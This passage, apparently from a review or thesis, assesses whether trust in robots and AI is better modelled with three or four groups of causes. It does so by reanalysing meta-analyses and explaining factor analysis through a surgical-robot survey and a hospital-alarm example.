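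People may also come to trust a partner because the partner trusts them. Cameron and colleagues call this reciprocal trust, and they criticise Hancock and colleagues for treating trust as running only from the user to the robot. Rahman tried something similar with a robot that calculated a score for its "trust" in the worker from the worker's performance and faults. As the score fell, the robot slowed its handovers from 70% of its top speed to 60% and then 40%, and angled its arm to soften any collision. Participants trusted this robot more than one that always used the default handover. The effect came from the interaction, because the robot's behaviour depended on the worker's. But Rahman produced it by changing only the robot's program, so a designer looking for ways to raise trust would find it under the machine factors.

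The case for a separate interaction group is therefore weak. Fit belongs in a product term, the division of work belongs with the task, and history belongs with the person's experience or in a model that follows trust over time. A heading for interaction might still remind researchers to watch people using the machine, because a questionnaire that asks about the person and the machine separately would miss what happens between them.

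### The nurse's trust under each scheme

The table sorts some causes of the nurse's trust in the alarm, first into three groups and then with one of the candidates added as a fourth. A dash means the item stays in its original group.

| Cause of the nurse's trust | Three groups | Task added | Organisation added | Other people added | Interaction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her general willingness to trust technology | Person | – | – | – | – |
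| What she has learned from using this alarm | Person | – | – | – | Interaction |
| The alarm's false-alarm rate | Machine | – | – | – | – |
| Whether she can adjust the alarm's limits | Machine | – | – | – | Interaction |
| How hard an oxygen reading is to judge | Context | Task | – | – | – |
| How many patients she has tonight | Context | Task | Organisation | – | – |
| The hospital's rules for answering alarms | Context | – | Organisation | – | – |
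| What her colleagues say about the alarm | Context | – | – | Other people | – |
| The noise and layout of the ward | Context | – | – | – | – |

Most of the factors in a fourth group come from the context group. The nurse's willingness to trust technology stays in the person group and the false-alarm rate stays in the machine group in every model, so a study of either would be classified the same way under any of them. Only an interaction group also takes factors from the person or machine group.

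The number of patients per nurse fits into two of the new groups. It is part of the nurse's job, but the hospital sets it when it decides how many staff to put on the ward. A model with both groups would need a rule for placing such factors.

The ability to adjust the alarm is a feature of the machine, but it matters only when someone uses it. *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* cites evidence that people are less averse to algorithms when they can adjust the output. A manufacturer could build in this control without knowing anything about the nurse, which is a reason to classify it as a machine factor.

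### The case for a fourth group

Much of the case for a fourth group is that the items under context can vary independently of each other. The nurse's task changes many times in a shift, whereas the ward's layout and the hospital's policies may not change all year. The same nurse might trust an alarm on a routine reading and doubt it on a difficult one. *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* cites research in which people delegated repetitive, low-stakes tasks to AI more willingly than complex, high-stakes judgements. Delegation is a form of reliance, so this is only indirect evidence about trust.

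Items under the same heading can also have opposite effects. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) puts mental workload, the nature of the task and time pressure under the environment. It reports that complex and demanding surroundings may reduce trust in a robot, because people struggle to follow what it is doing, while time pressure may lead them to rely on it too much. A researcher who averaged the two into one score for context might find no effect. A separate group for the task would not solve this problem, since workload and time pressure could both go into it, so the researcher would still have to score them separately.

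A fourth group might also help people decide who should fix a problem, such as alerts that staff have stopped trusting. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, report that clinicians override many medication warnings, and that researchers have linked this to a higher risk of prescribing errors. A hospital that blames the machine will ask the manufacturer for better alerts, but the number each nurse receives also depends on how many patients she has, which the manufacturer can't change. A group for organisational factors would prompt the hospital to look at its own staffing.

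The argument from independent variation supports adding a task group, while the argument from remedies supports adding an organisation group. They would divide context differently, which may be one reason authors have not agreed on a fourth group. Neither argument shows that a fourth group would predict trust better.

The best argument for including other people in a fourth group is that the three-group model makes them easy to forget. Cameron and colleagues cite a study that found it was not enough for a service robot to address only its main user, and that recommended attention to the whole group of people around it. Hancock and colleagues' model has a team subdivision that includes communication, but Cameron and colleagues' examples of communication mainly concern how a robot speaks to people, not what people tell each other about it.

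### The case against a fourth group

Each added group creates more boundaries to dispute. Three groups form three pairs, four form six, and Yagoda's five form ten. One of these boundaries is unclear in her first list, where "task" is both a heading and an item under context.

A task group would not settle the disputes about the existing headings either. Cameron and colleagues point out that a person's workload overlaps with the demands of the task. Experimenters use task complexity and multitasking to create workload, so a reviewer can't tell which factor an experiment was about. A task group would only move this overlap to the border between the person and the task. There is a similar dispute about the robot's physical presence, which *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* puts under the robot and *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* puts under task and environment.

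Some of the confusion comes from how the items are defined. Hancock and colleagues list a robot's behaviour separately from its dependability, failure rate and false alarms, and Cameron and colleagues ask what behaviour consists of if not these. All of these items are in the machine group, so adding a fourth group would not make them clearer. Better definitions would probably help more.

Splitting context would also leave fewer studies in each group, and Hancock and colleagues already had too few to calculate separate results for team and task.

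Some experiments would be hard to assign to one group even with a larger body of research. Cameron and colleagues discuss a well-known series in which volunteers ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant while keeping a log. They could control the plant by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The experimenters introduced faults to see how trust changed. A fault makes the machine less reliable but also gives the operator more to do, so either could reduce trust. In a three-group model, this makes it hard to separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the context or the person. In a four-group model, the effect of the machine would also be hard to separate from the effect of the task.

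Wong and colleagues account for the task without making it a group. They first define the task and its level of risk, then code each study for characteristics of the user, the system and the context, and they compare studies within each task. For the nurse, this would mean one three-group model of her trust in oxygen alarms and another of her trust in heart-rhythm alarms. The approach fits Rahman's suggestion that the effect of a fault depends on the task, because each task can have its own coefficients. However, it needs enough studies of each task to fit a model, and a model of a single task can't show how much the choice of task affects trust.

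## How much each group matters in the meta-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many separate studies. Most experiments on trust vary only one or two antecedents, so researchers rely on these averages to compare the person, the machine and the context. Hancock and his co-authors have produced most of the meta-analyses of trust in machines, and they sort the evidence under those three headings. Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, adds the task as a fourth.

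### From separate studies to one average

In a meta-analysis, researchers search for every study that measured trust, discard those that report too little to calculate an effect size, and convert each remaining result into one. A correlational study measures an antecedent and trust without changing either, and its effect size is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. An experiment changes the antecedent for only some participants, and its effect size is d, the difference in average trust between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation. Some meta-analyses use g, which is d with a small correction for small samples.

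The simplest way to pool correlations is to weight each one by its number of participants, n:

average r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …)

Suppose three studies each measure the correlation between how often an alarm is right and how much nurses trust it. The correlation is 0.10 in the first study, with 50 nurses, 0.30 in the second, with 100, and 0.50 in the third, with 50. Weighted by the number of nurses, the pooled correlation is (0.10 × 50 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.50 × 50) ÷ 200 = 0.30.

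Experiments and correlational studies can go on the same scale with a conversion that assumes two conditions of equal size:

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

A d of 0.71 is equivalent to an r of about 0.33. Squaring r gives the share of variance in trust associated with the antecedent, here 11%. The other 89% reflects other factors or measurement error. Hancock and colleagues follow the convention that an r of 0.10 is small, 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large.

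To compare groups, coders assign each effect size to a group, then average the effect sizes within each group. A study that varied an alarm's error rate goes under the machine, and one that varied the number of patients goes under the context. Each group's average therefore depends on how the coders sorted the studies.

### Robots, 1996 to 2010

Hancock and colleagues found 29 empirical studies of trust in robots, but only 19 publications were usable. Ten reported a total of 69 correlations that they could pool, and eleven reported a total of 47 experimental comparisons, so two must have reported both.

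Across all the antecedents, the average correlation with trust was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.31). The experiments gave an average d of 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89). The antecedents therefore account for about 7% of the variance in trust in the correlational studies and 11% in the experiments.

The robot group had the largest averages, with a correlation of 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) and a d of 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85). The environment had a correlation of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) and a d of 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71). The person had a correlation of 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) and a d of −0.02. Hancock and colleagues dismiss both weaker correlations because the intervals include zero, but the lower limit for the environment in their table is 0.02.

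The overall correlation of 0.26 is higher than the correlation for any of the three groups, probably because some studies count in more than one group. Eight studies contributed to the robot group, seven to the person group and four to the environment group, which makes 19 contributions from ten studies. A study with weak results in all three groups lowers each group's average but counts only once in the overall average.

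Only the robot group had enough studies to subdivide. Performance, such as reliability and failure rate, had a correlation with trust of 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) and an experimental effect size (d) of 0.71. Attributes, such as the robot's personality or its closeness to the user, had a correlation of 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) but a d of 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65). The d for performance came from only two studies, with similar values of 0.71 and 0.74.

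The experimental figure for the person also came from two studies, one with an effect of 0.01 and the other with an effect of −0.88. Their average can be −0.02 only if the first study received about 97% of the weight. The average therefore depends almost entirely on one master's thesis from 2003, and it is weak evidence that people's characteristics don't matter. Hancock and colleagues attribute the person group's weak results to a shortage of studies, and they list training, workload, self-confidence and propensity to trust among the subjects that needed more research.

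The confidence intervals for the correlations are probably too narrow, because they are not much wider than they would be if every study had been estimating the same correlation. The results varied widely between studies, and chance differences between samples account for only about 5% of the variance among the ten correlations. A rough correction is to divide the published variance between studies by the number of studies and build the interval from the result. The robot group's interval then runs from about −0.08 to 0.56, the person group's from −0.19 to 0.37, and the environment group's from −0.22 to 0.44. All three include zero, and they overlap too much to rank the groups by these correlations. The experiments are better evidence that the robot matters, because their results varied less and their average was further from zero.

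### Automation, robots again, and AI

The 2016 article *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, by Schaefer and three co-authors, pooled 164 experimental comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. The average effect was g = 0.48 for the comparisons and r = 0.34 for the correlations.

The person group had a much stronger effect on trust in this larger collection, with an experimental average of g = 0.49, against 0.53 for the machine group. Converted to r, these are 0.24 and 0.26, or about 6% and 7% of the variance in trust, so the two groups were nearly equal in experiments. The correlations were still stronger for the machine group, at 0.41 against 0.16.

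In 2016, Schaefer and colleagues had too few effects to calculate an average for the environment, even though the 2011 analysis had calculated one from four correlational studies and five experiments in a smaller collection. The 2016 team must have set a stricter minimum, left out some of the earlier studies, or classified some effects differently. In each case, the figure for the environment depended on the analysts' decisions as well as on the evidence.

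Hancock co-authored two further analyses in 2021. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) added newer studies to the 2011 collection and reported significant antecedents in all three groups. According to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the robot still mattered more than the person, but characteristics of the person had become significant. The summary's example is satisfaction with the interaction, which could be a result of trust as much as a cause.

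In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) meta-analysed data from 65 articles. They reported that the person, the AI system and the shared context all significantly predicted trust. They also compared chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body or persona. Their results cover reliability and also human-like features, which don't affect how well a system performs.

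In *Trust in AI*, a talk to a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) called the body of rigorous research "threadbare" and named human-AI teamwork and the effects of context as perhaps the most neglected subjects. He said his team took the categories for the AI analysis from its earlier model and chose the narrower topics within them based on the published studies. The analysis excluded people under 18 and medical populations, so it could include nurses but not their patients.

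### An analysis with four groups

Yu started from a theory of trust between people rather than from Hancock's headings. In that theory, A trusts B with respect to some matter X. Applied to AI, A is the person, B is the AI system and X is the task. Yu then added the wider social and organisational context as a fourth group. She notes that an established account of context in organisational research treats the task as part of context, but she separates the two to distinguish what the AI is trusted to do from the conditions in which trust develops.

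Her search ran to April 2023 and covered business, psychology, computer science and ergonomics. The final collection held 104 articles with 120 independent studies and 592 effect sizes. Most of this research predates the wide use of generative AI, which she leaves out. She converted every result to r and corrected it for the unreliability of questionnaires:

corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability of the antecedent's measure × reliability of the trust measure)

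If both measures have a reliability of 0.88, correcting for unreliability raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.28, so her figures are slightly higher than uncorrected ones would be.

**The machine.** Every antecedent that Yu reports in the AI group correlated significantly with trust, and the correlations were fairly similar in size. The quality of the information that the AI produces had the strongest correlation (0.37), followed by human-like features (0.32), the quality of the interaction (0.31), transparency (0.26) and performance (0.24). In the 2011 meta-analysis, performance had been by far the strongest part of the machine group.

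**The person.** Attitude towards technology had the highest correlation with trust of any antecedent in the four groups, at 0.65 (0.37 to 0.93). Attitude towards AI and propensity to trust both correlated with trust at 0.25, and experience with AI at 0.20. Age, gender and education were all within 0.04 of zero and not significant. These correlations vary so much that an average for the whole group would describe none of them well. The 0.65 may partly reflect overlap between the measures, since asking about a favourable attitude to technology is similar to asking about trust in one kind of technology.

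Among the task antecedents, complexity correlated with trust at 0.04, risk at 0.03 and uncertainty at 0.00. Similarity between the person and the AI, which Yu includes here, correlated at 0.46, but results varied so much across studies that the correlation was not significant. The only significant antecedent was whether an AI or a human performs the task, at 0.28 (0.18 to 0.39). That describes who is being trusted, though, so it could as easily go in the machine group.

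Social influence, meaning how strongly someone believes that people who matter to them think they should use AI, correlated with trust at 0.57 (0.49 to 0.65). It was the only context antecedent with at least three effect sizes. Yu's literature review had also placed leadership, organisational culture and regulation in this group, but they had too few effect sizes to pool.

The gap between social influence and the features of the task may be the best evidence so far for a separate task group. A context group containing both would average a correlation of 0.57 with several near zero, and the result would mislead anyone who used it to predict the effect of either. For example, a hospital might conclude that colleagues' opinions of the alarm and the difficulty of reading oxygen levels both matter moderately.

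But much of the gap between social influence and the task group may come from how researchers study them. Studies of social influence usually ask people what others think and how much they trust the AI in one questionnaire, and anyone inclined to give favourable answers will do so to both. This tendency doesn't raise the correlation when an experimenter sets a task's complexity. The task group's one significant result also depends on how researchers measure trust. The correlation between who performs the task and trust was only 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) when they measured trust as an attitude, but 0.47 (0.30 to 0.65) when they measured it as behaviour. A formal test found no significant difference between the types of measure, but the intervals don't overlap. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, most of this effect is on reliance rather than trust.

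Tasks may affect trust even though the averages are near zero. The studies of risk varied considerably around their average of 0.03, so risk may raise trust in some settings and lower it in others. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review that groups antecedents under the person, the AI and the context, reports that higher risk reduces trust. That may be true of only some of the systems in Yu's collection.

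### Team and task under the context heading

None of the earlier analyses gives a well-supported figure for the task alone. Hancock and colleagues had too few studies to separate the task from the team. Kaplan and colleagues list "contextual tasking" as a subcategory of the context group, but they have no separate subcategory for the surroundings.

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives separate figures of r = 0.27 for team factors and r = 0.17 for task factors. Kalluri attributes them to the 2021 update on robots and uses them as targets for a computer simulation of teams. The paper describes the update inconsistently, as 69 studies with 7,769 participants in one place and 142 studies with 7,458 participants in another. The 142 is the total of the rows in Kalluri's table. A study can appear in several rows, so the rows can add up to more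 studies than there were, but they shouldn't then add up to fewer participants than the whole collection. Until someone checks the figures against the original article, they are weak evidence about the task. Even if they are correct, the intervals for team (0.15 to 0.38) and task (0.07 to 0.27) overlap.

Yu's thesis therefore separates task from context most clearly, but its context group amounts to social influence. It has no pooled figure for the physical surroundings, such as noise or layout, or for an organisation's rules. Of the fourth groups that other authors propose, Yu's results compare two, the task and other people.

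### The results side by side

The table gives all effect sizes as r, converted from d or g where necessary. The number in brackets is how many studies each figure is based on, where the analysis gives it.

| Analysis | Person | Machine | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, robots, correlations | 0.09 (7) | 0.24 (8) | 0.11 (4) |
| Hancock and colleagues, robots, experiments | −0.01 (2) | 0.32 (8) | 0.23 (5) |
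| Schaefer and colleagues, automation, correlations | 0.16 | 0.41 | Too few to calculate |
| Schaefer and colleagues, automation, experiments | 0.24 | 0.26 | Too few to calculate |
| Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, robots, 2021 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Kaplan and colleagues, AI | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Yu, AI, range across antecedents | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.24 to 0.37 | Task: 0.00 to 0.46. Social influence: 0.57 |

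The person group had almost no effect in 2011 and a significant one in the later analyses. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), which proposes a framework for managing trust in teams of people and AI, attributes this to the change in technology. In its account, the person and the environment matter little for robots and more for AI, and teams that work closely with AI may need yet another set of antecedents. The 2021 update on robots makes this explanation less likely, because characteristics of the person became significant for robots too once more studies were available. With seven correlational studies and two experiments, the 2011 analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

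Statistical significance does not show how large an effect is. A large collection of studies can make a correlation of 0.10 significant, even though it accounts for 1% of the variance. If all three groups are significant, the machine could still matter ten times as much as the person, or the two could matter equally.

Correlational studies and experiments also give different results for the machine. Among the automation studies, the machine's correlation was 0.41 but its converted experimental effect was 0.26. In correlational studies, people often rate both a machine's reliability and their trust in it, and someone who trusts a machine will tend to rate it as reliable. In Szabó and colleagues' surgical-robot survey, for example, ratings of the robot's reliability correlated with willingness to have the operation at 0.78. An experimenter who sets the machine's error rate avoids this problem,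 but the effect then depends on how far apart the conditions are. Comparing a nearly perfect patient alarm with one that is wrong half the time will produce a larger d than comparing two good alarms, so a group can look important because its experimenters chose large contrasts.

The correlations for machine factors also depend on whether researchers measure trust as an attitude or as behaviour. In the studies Yu collected, AI performance correlated with trust at 0.28 for attitudes and 0.14 for behaviour. Older people reported slightly less trust than younger people (−0.06) but showed slightly more in their behaviour (0.13). An average across both kinds of measure therefore depends on the proportion of each.

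Other recent meta-analyses pool larger samples but measure something other than trust. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance of AI depends on characteristics such as its capability, role and human-like features. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people on consumers' resistance to AI. The average effect was d = −0.21, or an r of about −0.10, and effects varied strongly with context. These results can't fill the gaps in the table, because someone can accept a system they don't trust if the alternative is worse.

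### Why the averages cannot choose between three groups and four

*Evolving Trust in Robots* shows that each of the three categories contains antecedents that predict trust. The paper claims to validate the categories, but if researchers sorted the same antecedents alphabetically into three groups, each group would probably have a significant average too.

In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) sorted studies of robots into four categories of their own, based on the kind of vulnerability that users faced. Their first model treated each category as a separate predictor, which in effect tests whether the categories' averages differ from zero, and the result was significant. Their second model examined how the categories related to one another, which in effect tests whether the averages differ from each other, and the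 result was not significant. All four categories may hold real effects, but the data gave no reason to think that the divisions between them mattered.

Even a significant difference between groups wouldn't show how many groups there should be. The coders fixed the headings before they calculated anything, and another team could have put an effect under a different heading. Yu and a co-author independently coded 30% of the articles and agreed well on matters such as sample size and type of measure (an average kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yu then assigned the variables to the four groups herself, so the kappa doesn't show whether someone else would have grouped them the same way. If the choice between an AI and a human performer were classified under the machine instead of the task, the task group would have no significant antecedent. The correlation would still be 0.28, but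 the averages for both groups would change, and so would their apparent importance.

Adding a fourth group also makes the averages less precise. The environment group in 2011 had four correlational studies, and a rough interval that allows for the differences between them extends 0.33 on either side of the average. Dividing them evenly would leave two studies in each new group and widen the interval to about 0.46 on either side, assuming the studies varied as much as before. Each average could then be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. Even with 592 effect sizes, Yu could pool only one antecedent for the context.

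The analyses also don't account for whether a machine deserves trust, so a positive effect means only that people trust it more. Hancock warned in his talk that people could use the AI model to increase trust "even in malevolent systems". In Yu's results, human-like features correlated more strongly with trust (0.32) than performance did (0.24). A hospital that used those correlations to decide what to change might give its alarm a friendly voice before reducing the false alerts.

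To compare the schemes fairly, researchers would code the same set of effects under three headings and again under four, then check which version leaves less unexplained variation between studies. The coders would need to work independently and without knowing the effect sizes. Such a test would still compare averages from different samples of people, who answered different questions about different machines. It could show that the effects of tasks differ in size from the effects of organisations, but not how much knowing a nurse's task improves a prediction of her trust that already includes her experience and the alarm's error rate.

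## Whether survey answers fall into three or four groups

A survey that asks the same people about many antecedents can show whether one person's opinions of a machine, a task and an organisation go together, which the meta-analyses can't. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to work out from the answers which questions belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, they assign each question to a factor beforehand and check how well that arrangement fits the answers.

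### Loadings, uniqueness and factor correlations

Both methods start from the correlations between questions. Fourteen questions have 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 correlations, and the analyst looks for a few latent factors that would produce roughly the same 91 numbers. When there is only one factor, the square of a question's loading is the share of the variance in its answers that the factor explains. The rest is the question's uniqueness:

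uniqueness = 1 − loading²

*Psychometric evaluation of a new love scale* describes a scale with 14 questions on a single factor. The strongest question has a loading of 0.781, so the factor explains 61% of the variance in answers to it, leaving a uniqueness of 0.39. The weakest has a loading of 0.356 and a uniqueness of 0.87. High uniqueness can mean that a question concerns something else or that people answer it inconsistently, and the analysis doesn't show which.

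If each question loads on only one factor, the model predicts the correlation between any two questions:

predicted correlation = loading of one × loading of the other × correlation between their factors

The predicted correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings and the correlation between their factors. If two questions with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 belong to the same factor, their predicted correlation is 0.56. If they belong to different factors that correlate at 0.5, it falls to 0.28. When two factors correlate at nearly 1, a model that separates them predicts almost the same correlations as one that merges them, so it can be hard to tell three factors from four.

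In an exploratory analysis, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. Analysts therefore rotate the solution, choosing the set that is easiest to interpret, usually one where each question has one large loading and the others are close to zero. Some rotations force the factors to be uncorrelated. Oblique rotations, which let them correlate, suit the antecedents of trust better because someone who likes robots will probably give favourable answers about several of them.

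### How analysts choose the number of factors

Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, call choosing the number of factors the most important decision in factor analysis. Most rules for making this choice use eigenvalues. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it explains across all the questions, in units of one question's variance. Under the Kaiser rule, the analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue of at least 1, meaning that it explains at least as much variance as a single question. Van der Eijk and Rose report that this is the rule social researchers use most, although methodologists almost unanimously reject it. One reason, according to *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, is that chance can push an eigenvalue above 1 when there is no further factor.

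Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue from random data. The analyst generates perhaps 100 sets of random answers, with the same number of questions and respondents as the real survey. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale*, the first four eigenvalues were 14.97, 1.51, 0.57 and 0.36, against random thresholds of 0.40, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23. The fifth was 0.15, below its threshold of 0.20, so the method supported four factors. But the first eigenvalue was about 40 times as large as the fourth, which shows that a factor can pass this test and still explain very little of the variation in answers.

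The rules for choosing the number of factors can also disagree. In *Factor analysis validates the internal structure of the Cerebellar Neuropsychiatric Rating Scale*, the Kaiser rule gave five factors, the last with an eigenvalue of only 1.008, and parallel analysis gave seven. The researchers fitted models with five, six and seven. *Exploratory and Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Religiosity. A Four-Factor Conceptual Model* (2017) describes a similar method called bracketing, in which the analyst also fits models with one factor more and one fewer than the rules recommend. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), several rules gave no clear answer, and the researchers chose two factors partly because of earlier theory.

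Simulations, in which researchers know the true number of factors, show that methods for counting factors can err in either direction. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of answers on five-point scales, all produced by a single underlying variable. The Kaiser rule often gave too many factors, and so did parallel analysis in some common conditions, especially with more than eight questions. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* simulated 200 respondents and four true factors. There, the Kaiser rule tended to give too few factors in exploratory factor analysis, while parallel analysis did well.

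### The survey on surgical robots

In a survey about surgical robots by Szabó and colleagues, 197 people answered sixteen questions on seven-point scales. Their average age was 28.9, 143 were women, and 86 worked or studied in health care. The researchers dropped two questions. One was about transparency and correlated highly with several other questions. The other was about frequent errors and correlated at 0.885 with the question about large errors.

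Exploratory factor analysis of the other fourteen gave the three factors in the table. The last column is 1 minus the question's uniqueness.

| Question | Factor | Loading | Loading squared | Share explained by all three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to trust technology | Characteristics and reliability | 0.818 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Whether the robot makes work easier | Characteristics and reliability | 0.788 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
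| Designer's reputation | Characteristics and reliability | 0.737 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Surgeon's competence with the robot | Characteristics and reliability | 0.729 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Experience with machines | Characteristics and reliability | 0.687 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Reliability | Characteristics and reliability | 0.546 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Appearance | Characteristics and reliability | 0.534 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
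| Cultural influence | Characteristics and reliability | 0.496 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Riskiness of the surgery | Perceived risk | 0.897 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stress | Perceived risk | 0.789 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Errors | Perceived risk | 0.647 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Predictability | Knowledge of the robot | 0.908 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Experience with the surgical robot | Knowledge of the robot | 0.596 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Understanding how it works | Knowledge of the robot | 0.584 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

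The fourteen uniquenesses add up to 5.89 out of 14, so the three factors explain about 58% of the variance. This is about twice the 28% that three factors explained in *Integrating artificial intelligence into veterinary education*, a survey of students' views on AI. But adding a factor nearly always raises the share explained, so 58% is no evidence that three is the right number.

The factors almost certainly correlate, because the last column is smaller than the squared loading for five questions, including predictability (0.78 against 0.82). This could not happen with uncorrelated factors, since the variance a question shares with each factor would add up. Szabó and colleagues do not report the correlations, so it is unclear how close any two factors are to being the same factor.

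Some questions also depend on more than one factor. The factor that the reliability question is assigned to explains 30% of the variance in its answers, while all three factors together explain 61%. The question about errors has the next-largest gap, with 42% explained by its own factor and 63% by all three. These two questions had the strongest positive and negative correlations with willingness to have robotic surgery, so the most useful questions for predicting willingness are also among the hardest to assign to a single group.

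Szabó and colleagues do not say how they extracted the factors or why they kept three. They report no fit index and no results for four factors. The simulations don't help much, because the Kaiser rule might have found too few factors with about 200 respondents, while rating scales tend to produce too many.

A fourth factor, if there is one, is most likely to be among the eight questions on characteristics and reliability, which cover the robot, its designer, the surgeon and the respondent. Three of these questions, on appearance, cultural influence and the surgeon's competence, are among the four with the highest uniqueness, or unexplained variance. Some of that variance might come from a fourth factor, but it could equally be noise, since the survey asked only one question about each antecedent. The survey also had little chance of finding a task group, because a single question can't form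 a shared factor. The question labelled work difficulty also asks whether the robot makes work easier, which is a benefit of the machine.

The three factors relate differently to other measures, which is some evidence that they are distinct. Szabó and colleagues also gave respondents an existing questionnaire, the Multi-dimensional Robot Attitude Scale. General negative attitudes towards robots correlated at −0.45 with the score for characteristics and reliability and −0.49 with the score for risk, on which a higher number means less perceived risk. The correlation with knowledge was only −0.19. Respondents from health care also saw less risk and knew more about the robot than other respondents, but did not differ significantly from them on characteristics and reliability. A fourth factor would be more convincing if it also showed differences of this kind.

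### Three factors against four

A confirmatory model has fewer free parameters than an exploratory one because the analyst fixes most loadings at zero. Its degrees of freedom are the number of variances and covariances in the data minus the number of free parameters. Fourteen questions have 14 × 15 ÷ 2 = 105 variances and covariances. The table covers models in which each question loads on one factor and the factors can correlate.

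| | One factor | Three factors | Four factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances and covariances | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Loadings to estimate | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Unique variances to estimate | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Factor correlations to estimate | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Degrees of freedom, confirmatory | 77 | 74 | 71 |
| Degrees of freedom, exploratory | 77 | 52 | 41 |

The last row uses a formula from He, Wang and Xu (2020), in *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis*, in which p is the number of questions and k the number of factors:

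degrees of freedom = ((p − k)² − p − k) ÷ 2

The chi-square statistic, χ², measures the gap between the correlations the model predicts and those in the data. If the model is right, χ² should be close to its degrees of freedom. After exploring the love scale on one sample, its researchers fitted a one-factor confirmatory model to 325 new people and got a χ² of 150.88 on 77 degrees of freedom. A correct model would produce a χ² above about 98 only 5% of the time, so a strict test rejects this one.

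Researchers rarely stop there, because in a large sample χ² can reject a model for trivial errors. They also report indices of fit. One is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which spreads the misfit over the degrees of freedom and the sample size, n:

RMSEA = √((χ² − degrees of freedom) ÷ (degrees of freedom × (n − 1)))

For the love scale, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is √(73.88 ÷ (77 × 324)) = 0.054. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) compare the model with one in which no questions are related. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is a kind of average gap between predicted and observed correlations. *Translation and measurement properties of pregnancy and childbirth questionnaire* uses typical cut-offs of RMSEA below 0.08, SRMR below 0.10, and CFI and TLI above 0.90. The love scale meets all four cut-offs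 even though it fails the strict test.

To compare three factors with four, an analyst fits both models to the same answers and subtracts the four-factor model's χ² from the three-factor model's. Szabó and colleagues ran no confirmatory models, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 197 people answered fourteen questions, and the three-factor model had a χ² of 150 on 74 degrees of freedom and the four-factor model 140 on 71. The difference is 10 on 3 degrees of freedom. If three factors were enough, the difference would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time, so the test favours four. But the RMSEA would fall only from 0.072 to 0.070, so the test can favour a fourth factor that barely improves the fit.

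The 5% figure is only approximate. It comes from Wilks' theorem, which gives the distribution of the difference when certain conditions hold. One condition is that the true values lie away from the edge of the range that the larger model allows. A confirmatory three-factor model doesn't meet it, because it is a four-factor model in which two factors correlate at exactly 1, the highest possible correlation. *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables* (Chen, Moustaki and Zhang, 2020) shows the problem in a different model, where a variance is exactly zero. There the usual test is too cautious, so it can miss a real difference.

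In exploratory analysis, the test errs in the opposite direction. When the second factor does not exist, its loadings can't be estimated uniquely from the data, which violates another of the theorem's conditions. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets with one true factor, six questions and 5,000 respondents each, and tested one factor against two. The test wrongly rejected one factor in favor of two in 10.8% of the datasets, instead of the expected 5%. With samples this large, sample size can't explain the excess. Their test of the one-factor model against the raw data, with no second factor involved, worked as it should.

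He and colleagues show that the usual approximation for that second kind of test also has a limit. It begins to fail as the number of questions approaches the square root of the number of respondents. Szabó and colleagues' survey is right at that point, since it had 197 respondents and the square root of 197 is 14.04. A standard correction raises the limit to the two-thirds power of the number of respondents, or about 34 questions for this survey.

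Both results assume normally distributed answers, but people can only choose whole numbers on a seven-point scale. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated answers on five-point scales and found that tests of fit rejected the correct one-factor model in the overwhelming majority of cases. For the same reason, a difference test on seven-point ratings could well favour a fourth factor even if three is the correct number.

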